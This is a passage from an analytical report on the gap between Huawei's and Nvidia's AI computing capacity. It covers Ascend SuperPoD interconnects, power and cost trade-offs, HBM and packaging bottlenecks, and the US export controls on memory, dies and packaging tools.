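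Both companies have since developed newer systems. 华尔街见闻 reports that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 processors and was rated at 2,000 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision. Based on Epoch AI's figures for single chips, a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s would provide about 970 PFLOPS, and a rack of 72 Rubins, which Nvidia was due to ship in the second half of 2026, would provide about 2,500. Huawei's system has about fourteen times as many processors as either rack, but only about twice the computing power of the B300 rack and less than that of the Rubin rack.

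Nvidia's lead per chip depends heavily on which Ascend chip it is compared with. Epoch AI expects the lead to grow from nearly 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure is for Rubin against the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives early in 2027 and in quantity, the gap that year will be closer to 9 times, which is still wider than in 2026.

### Joining thousands of processors

Ordinary clusters use one communication protocol inside a server and others between servers and racks, and translating between them takes time. Huawei's UnifiedBus replaces them with a single protocol that lets one processor read another's memory directly. He Tingbo says this cuts the delay from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds. The Atlas 950 on exhibit was rated at 3 microseconds for a round trip, thirty times as long, though the two figures may cover different distances. Epoch AI says Huawei's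 current systems still use separate networks for some kinds of traffic.

Copper cables can carry several terabits per second only over short distances, so Huawei uses optical links. The CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical modules, or 18 for each processor. A newer device, Hi-ONE, converts electrical signals to light about 5 cm from the processor and can send the light 100 metres. In the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which connects 4,096 processors, 5,500 of these devices replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW, according to Huawei (2026). The saving is useful, but at about 134 W per processor it is less than a tenth of the power used by each processor and its share of the rest of the system.

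The number of processors in a SuperPoD is a poor guide to how well they work together. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 processors can send data at once at their full speed of 900 GB per second each. Processors in the CloudMatrix can do the same at about 400 GB per second. Huawei's larger design has 8,192 processors, arranged in 8 pods of 16 racks with 64 processors per rack, and distant processors have to share links. Each processor can send data into the network at a stated bandwidth of about 1 TB per second, but the data may reach a distant processor more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which would show how severe the congestion could get.

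The bandwidth between Nvidia's processors also drops steeply, to 100 GB per second, once data leaves the rack. A large SuperPoD can therefore be better for work that does not fit on 72 processors. Many recent AI models consist of hundreds of "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* says Huawei's software can spread such a model over 320 dies, with one expert on each. The messages between dies are small, so limited bandwidth matters less.

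For training, Huawei's evidence is weaker. Its executives say that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster of 100,000 processors, and that UnifiedBus raises the share of theoretical computing power such a cluster uses from 20% to 35%, a gain of 1.75 times. That gain requires cutting running time by 43%, so the two claims are consistent only if UnifiedBus removes almost all the communication delay. *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (财经网, 2026) reports that Huawei's own simulation gave a gain of 2.75 times, which would require communication to take at least 64% of the time, or some other improvement as well. Independent measurements on a working cluster would be better evidence than either figure.

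### What cheap electricity can pay for

Patel and colleagues argue that power is not a limiting factor in China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid. A rough calculation supports them on cost. Epoch AI's projection for a future Huawei building implies about 1.8 kW for each Ascend 950DT, including its share of the rest of the system's power. Matching one B300's rated 4-bit performance takes nearly seven 950DTs, which would use about 12 kW. The B300 itself needs about 2 kW if its rack uses as much power as the GB200's. At an illustrative 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $5,400 a year for each B300 replaced.

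Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, so the seven Ascends needed to match one B300 cost about $95,000 more. Even free electricity would not make up the difference. Huawei's chip compares better when memory bandwidth matters more than computing power, because the two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar.

Cheap power may also become less useful in making up for weaker chips. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. China could supply two or three times as much electricity as its rivals use for the same work, but if it needed twenty or thirty times as much, matching their total computing would strain even its grid.

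More electricity does not prevent failures either. If each optical module ran for an average of a million hours before failing, again an illustrative figure, a system with 6,912 modules would lose one about every six days, and one with 48,000 would lose one about every 21 hours. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia designed a 256-processor optical system in 2022 but never produced it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has made more progress. It says it has already deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of the 910C generation, and that the Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year.

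For now, Epoch AI finds, the supply of HBM limits Ascend production before the shortage of wafers that sceptics point to. A 300 mm wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. At the illustrative 45% yield, about 64 of them would work, enough for 32 two-die processors. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2025. On these numbers, the million or so Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take less than one month's output, although SMIC also has to supply phone chips and other customers, and its real yields may be lower.

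Wafer supply would become the limit if China tried to match its rivals' output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026. Matching that with Ascend 950s would take about 46 million processors and, at the same yield, around 120,000 wafers a month, more than twice the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues gave for SMIC.

### Estimates of the total gap

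RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the United States' advantage lies more in its total computing power than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI has since made the most detailed estimate of the gap between the two countries' leading suppliers, Huawei and Nvidia, which Somala and Bye (2026) summarise in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. It estimates how many of Huawei's Ascend processors the available HBM can support, including stockpiled and smuggled memory, and multiplies the number of each type by its computing power. For 2026, it arrives at 1.5 million processors with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's total. The share could be as high as 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty range.

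If Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay around 1% until 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

These estimates compare only two companies. They leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and the American company Google, which already connects 9,216 of its own AI processors in one system. They are also based on theoretical speed. The gap in real speed is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature, but the gap in memory bandwidth is narrower.

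The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in AI chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times its figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei is 88 million, nearly four times Nvidia's expected output for 2026. CFR must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production or used a different measure. A weaker claim would be enough to support its conclusion that Huawei can't catch up soon.

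As a separate check, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from the number and size of its cooling units, then used sales estimates to work out which chips were probably inside. In November 2026 they put the working total at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent in computing capacity to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

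The range is wide, and China could spread its processors over more sites than the United States does. But Cottier and Bye searched for larger Chinese data centres and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site uses 170 MW for computing and projects that a building of Ascend 950DTs will open there in early 2028. That building would need about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, up from the site's current 2.1 kW. On this measure, moving to processors that China can make itself increases the electricity penalty.

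### Whether China needs parity

Advocates can reply that China needs enough computing power for its own users, regardless of what Nvidia sells elsewhere. This argument is most persuasive for inference, which means running finished models. Different users' requests don't depend on each other, so a company can divide them among many weaker processors. It is weaker for training because processors repeatedly have to exchange results before any can continue.

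Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around inference, with a different version of the chip for each of two stages. A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory bandwidth, so the 950PR handles this stage with cheaper memory. The model then writes its answer piece by piece and rereads its stored data for each piece, so the 950DT handles this stage with faster memory. This division saves scarce HBM for the stage that needs it.

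Some evidence suggests that many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 processors already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. "Substantial" is imprecise, but it does describe real use by a leading developer. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that DeepSeek still ran most of its output on Western hardware.

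Training has gone less well. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. If the claim is true, Chinese processors can now train very large models, though it does not establish how much longer the training took or how much more it cost.

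In September 2026, Huawei shelved the worldwide rollout of its AI chips because it could not make enough even for Chinese customers, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). It still planned to rent Ascend 950 computing power to foreign customers from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

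Huawei also expects this demand to grow much faster than its processors improve. It estimates China's use of AI models at about 500 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in 2026 and forecasts about 2,000 times as many by 2030. If each yearly Ascend generation doubles in computing power, a processor in 2030 will be 16 times as fast as one today. The remaining 125-fold increase would have to come from more efficient models, better software and far more processors.

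## Whether China can get the packaging and memory it needs

An AI processor made from older dies still needs a factory that can package them, machines for that factory, and HBM to place beside the logic. For two years after October 2022, US controls did not restrict most of these. Huawei and other Chinese companies could buy HBM in large quantities, mainly from Samsung, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains.

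### Controls on memory and packaging tools

That changed on 2 December 2024 with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, noted that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. It restricted HBM using a new measure:

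bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB per second) / area of the stack or package (mm²)

Exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China requires a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB per second per mm² of stack area, and the bureau refuses licences for Chinese companies by default. Every HBM stack in production when the limit was set exceeded it. A limit on each stack's total bandwidth would have been easier to avoid, because designers could have used a larger number of smaller stacks.

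In the rule, 3.3 is the ceiling for an exception to the country-wide ban, although CSIS gives it as the point where the ban begins. Below 3.3, American and allied suppliers can ship HBM to China without applying for a licence, under tight conditions that rule out AI processors like Huawei's. HBM2, which dates from 2016, falls between the ban's actual threshold and 3.3. A stack with roughly HBM2's figures, 256 GB per second from about 92 mm², has a density of 2.8. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix, although both are South Korean, because they make their memory with American equipment.

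The bureau also restricted tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical copper connections that run through each die in an HBM stack. The rule covers machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 µm a minute and with less than 2% variation. It also covers machines that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the finished vias, and software for designing complex multi-die packages. It doesn't cover machines for hybrid bonding, but Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, want the United States to restrict those too.

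The HBM controls had other gaps. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply, which gave Chinese buyers a month to stock up. The HBM limit also doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, which falls under the limits for processors instead. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by attaching Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has ended, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal.

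The bureau also left CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, off its Entity List, although it added XMC, another Chinese company developing HBM. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* interprets this as a bet that the controls on etching tools would be enough to hold CXMT back. Grunewald and Akula attribute the omission to lobbying by Japan, whose toolmaker Tokyo Electron earns 45% of its revenue in China.

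### Ordering dies abroad

A Chinese designer could also try to order dies from a foreign foundry and combine them later. Foundries already had to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau worried that a customer would order a die with slightly fewer transistors and have a packaging company build it into a restricted processor.

Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* has required foundries to presume that any logic die made at 16/14 nm or below is for a restricted data-centre processor. A foundry can set the presumption aside if the bureau trusts the die's designer. Otherwise, either the foundry, working outside China, or an approved packaging company must package the die and confirm that the whole package contains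 fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The transistor count includes every die in the package, so splitting a design into chiplets no longer helps. The bureau estimates the count by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of its process. At the 108 million transistors per mm² that SemiAnalysis gives for TSMC's N6, 30 billion transistors take up about 280 mm². Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 1,330 mm² of logic, nearly five times that area.

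The bureau approved 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor. Companies with headquarters in China can't join the list, because the bureau expects them to face pressure to give foundries false information. This presumption doesn't stop these companies from packaging dies for trusted designers such as AMD. The rule also doesn't cover dies that SMIC makes in China or conventional 28 nm dies from abroad. A shell company could still try to deceive a foundry, as Huawei's purchases through Sophgo suggest, but it would now also have to get past the packaging check.

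Washington has since tightened some rules and relaxed others. Until 13 April 2026, the bureau trusted designers in Taiwan and many allied countries if they agreed to report on their orders. Designers now have to apply for approval, and their provisional status lasts only 180 days. But in November 2025, the bureau suspended for a year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies.

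In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began to review some AI chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The change made Nvidia's H200 eligible for approval, subject to customer screening and testing in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The H200 comes with its own HBM, so it helps Chinese data centres directly but doesn't give Huawei any memory for its own packages.

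### Chinese packaging companies

TSMC's CoWoS is the standard for judging Chinese packaging because it joins large processors to HBM in volume for customers such as Nvidia. CoWoS has four main Chinese challengers. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* describes their business and plans, and the table separates what they already do from what they are still preparing.

| Company | Established work | Still in preparation |
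|---|---|---|
| JCET | Multi-chip packages under the name XDFOI | Further 2.5D and 3D packaging |
| Tongfu | Packaging for AMD in Suzhou and Penang | 3 nm multi-chip packages, which have passed validation in Penang |
| Huatian | Mostly conventional packaging | Volume production of 2.5D packages, and a 10 billion yuan expansion |
| SJ Semiconductor | One of mainland China's more mature 2.5D operations | 3D packages with very dense connections, funded by a share offering |

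JCET announced in January 2023 that its XDFOI packaging process had entered volume production and that the company had shipped 4 nm multi-chip packages of up to about 1,500 mm² to a foreign customer. By 2024 TSMC could make CoWoS interposers of about 2,800 mm², and the interposer is only the wiring layer inside a package, so the full package is larger. JCET advertises wiring 2 µm wide, while TSMC's silicon interposers use lines narrower than 1 µm. JCET's process can therefore join advanced dies, but by these figures it trails CoWoS in both size and connection density.

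Tongfu has the strongest evidence of quality because it packages chips for AMD, a demanding customer with other suppliers to choose from. But AMD's server processors have mostly connected their dies through an ordinary package substrate, which is easier than mounting HBM on an interposer. A supplier can also pass validation without being able to produce in volume. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) shows how many companies are entering the field, but not how many working packages they can make.

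Liao gives no monthly capacity or yield for any of the four, so the comparison with TSMC doesn't cover how much they can produce. But we can estimate how much capacity China needs. If each Ascend used a 1,600 mm² interposer (an illustrative size), about 28 would fit on a wafer. The 1.5 million processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would require about 4,500 interposer wafers a month, before any losses. Matching Nvidia's output with 46 million Ascend 950s would take about 137,000 a month. Chinese companies could plausibly reach the smaller number with a few dedicated lines, but the larger one would require a huge new industry.

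Poor packaging yield would also waste scarce memory, because the HBM in a failed package is usually lost too. Grunewald and Akula assume that 70% of Chinese AI packages work. Raising that to 95% would produce 36% more processors from the same supply of HBM. Liao lists yield control and HBM integration among the areas where Chinese companies still lag.

### Bonding machines

Hybrid bonding needs its own machines, which come in two main types. Wafer-to-wafer machines join two whole wafers, which the manufacturer then cuts into pairs of bonded dies. Die-to-wafer machines place individual dies on a wafer, so the manufacturer can test those dies first and use only good ones. Die-to-wafer machines can also combine dies of different sizes.

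Huawei has concentrated on wafer-to-wafer bonding because the machines for it are easier to buy, according to B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted by TechSoda. Yang said that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control die-to-wafer equipment, while the Austrian company EVG is still a source of wafer-to-wafer machines.

This is hard to reconcile with the December 2024 rule, which did not add bonding machines, or with Grunewald and Akula's account. Yang may have been referring to restrictions on particular buyers, since the United States bars sales of a much wider range of equipment to SMIC and other companies close to Huawei than to China as a whole. Suppliers may also refuse sales that the rules allow. Without a specific Dutch or Japanese control to support it, Yang's distinction is better read as describing access in practice than as describing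 the law.

The distinction matters more for AI processors than for phones, because large dies are more likely to contain defects. At the defect rate used earlier for dies the size of the Ascend 950's, testing the dies before bonding them could give Huawei nearly three times as many working pairs from the same wafers, assuming perfect bonding.

Chinese toolmakers are trying to end the dependence on foreign machines. Yang said that Naura and Piotech, with money from a state investment fund, supply bonding tools capable of the 1.5 µm spacing in Huawei's phone chip. The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that Huawei can get bonds that close together in a commercial product, but a Chinese machine may not have made them.

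AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Korean newspaper report, is more cautious about domestic tools. It describes much of the new equipment as still in early validation and singles out two products as worth watching: Naura's bonding machines and AMEC's plasma dicing machines, which cut wafers into dies by etching. In October, Hsiao's *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (2026) reported that China's largest equipment makers were buying their way into hybrid bonding. That suggests they did not want to rely only on their own development.

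### Why memory may be the tighter limit

An AI processor without HBM can still calculate quickly, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If a model has to read 40 GB of stored data for each token it writes, the Ascend 950DT's memory, at 4 TB per second, would allow at most 100 tokens a second for one user. Eight channels of ordinary server memory, at about 0.4 TB per second, would allow about 10. Serving several users at once reduces the loss, because some of the data can be read once for all of them, but doesn't eliminate it.

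To make HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of holes through a DRAM wafer, fills them with copper and thins the wafer until the copper shows on the other side. It then stacks the dies, often eight or more, on a base die that communicates with the processor. Errors accumulate with each layer. If each of eight attachments succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks work, but at 95% only 66% do. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production.

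China prepared for the controls by buying early. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before the restrictions took effect. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so:

13 million stacks / 8 = about 1.6 million processors

Their figure assumes that every package works. With the 70% yield they use elsewhere, the total falls to about 1.1 million. Some of the memory belonged to companies other than Huawei. If an Ascend 950 needs as many stacks as a 910C, the 1.5 million processors expected in 2026 would use 12 million stacks, almost the whole stockpile. The stockpile gave Huawei time, but it can't support production at this rate for long.

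Domestic supply therefore has to grow quickly. In December 2024, according to Rhodium Group, no Chinese company could make even HBM2E, the version that Samsung supplied for the Ascend 910B. By February 2026 CXMT was making HBM2 and reportedly skipping a generation to work on HBM3, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders. Grunewald and Akula forecast that China would make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. Their arithmetic works only if "dies" means complete stacks:

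7 million stacks × 0.7 / 8 = about 610,000 processors

If they meant single DRAM dies, with eight in each stack, the result would be only about 77,000 Ascend 950s. The larger figure of 610,000 fits better with Epoch AI's work. At 0.5 H100-equivalents each, that many chips would equal about 1.3% of Nvidia's expected computing power for 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 1% if Huawei is limited to Chinese memory. Both estimates are forecasts, and Grunewald and Akula call theirs highly uncertain.

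Huawei announced its own HBM in September 2025. Grunewald and Akula thought CXMT might make most of it, or Huawei might do so with partners. Ascend 950s were in commercial use by late 2026, but that doesn't show who made the DRAM in their HBM. Epoch AI found that HBM limits Ascend production more than wafers do, which suggests that neither Huawei nor CXMT could yet make enough HBM.

CXMT's progress also depends on foreign machines, including lithography equipment from ASML and other tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. According to one analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula, CXMT has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, but will then find it harder to expand and to move to newer generations.

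### Bonding memory directly onto logic

Some Chinese designers hope to avoid HBM altogether. Li (2026), in *China's AI chips hit three walls*, describes a wider bet on 3D memory, in which the boldest proposal is Wei Shaojun's plan to bond 18 nm DRAM to 14 nm logic. Wei also heads Dongfang Suanxin, which is trying to build such chips. The company was founded in 2024 and first spoke publicly in July 2026, according to Cao (2026), in *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*. It says it combines 3D-stacked memory with "software-defined chips" and relies entirely on a domestic supply chain.

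The approach would avoid the edge problem, because the memory would connect across the whole face of the logic die. Neither an interposer nor conventional HBM would be necessary for that data any longer.

Capacity is a bigger problem than bandwidth. The January 2025 rule treats 0.20 gigabits per mm² as the density of 18 nm DRAM in actual production. A layer covering 800 mm² of logic, the total in an Ascend 950, would therefore hold:

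0.20 × 800 = 160 gigabits, or 20 GB

The Ascend 950DT has 144 GB of memory. A designer would need more than seven layers of DRAM to match that. Otherwise, each model would have to be split across about seven times as many processors. A single layer could still work well for small models, or as a fast store backed by slower memory outside the package.

Adding layers brings back much of the difficulty of making HBM. Signals and power have to pass through the lower DRAM dies, which requires TSVs, and the same January rule classifies DRAM with more than 3,000 TSVs per die as advanced. American suppliers therefore face restrictions on equipping a Chinese factory that makes such DRAM, even if the memory cells use older technology. Heat from a busy AI processor is also a problem for DRAM stacked on top of it, because DRAM loses its stored charge faster when it is hot and has to be refreshed more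 often.

Existing products support only part of Wei's case. Neither the Kirin 9050 Pro nor the hybrid-bonded cryptocurrency miner has to hold a large AI model or remove hundreds of watts of heat. Wei's energy and performance figures are still only claims, as is Dongfang Suanxin's description of its supply chain as domestic. Even if every supplier is Chinese, their factories may depend on imported machines, as CXMT's do. To test Wei's claims, the company would have to run a known model on a finished chip and publish its speed, power use and memory capacity alongside those of a specific Nvidia processor.
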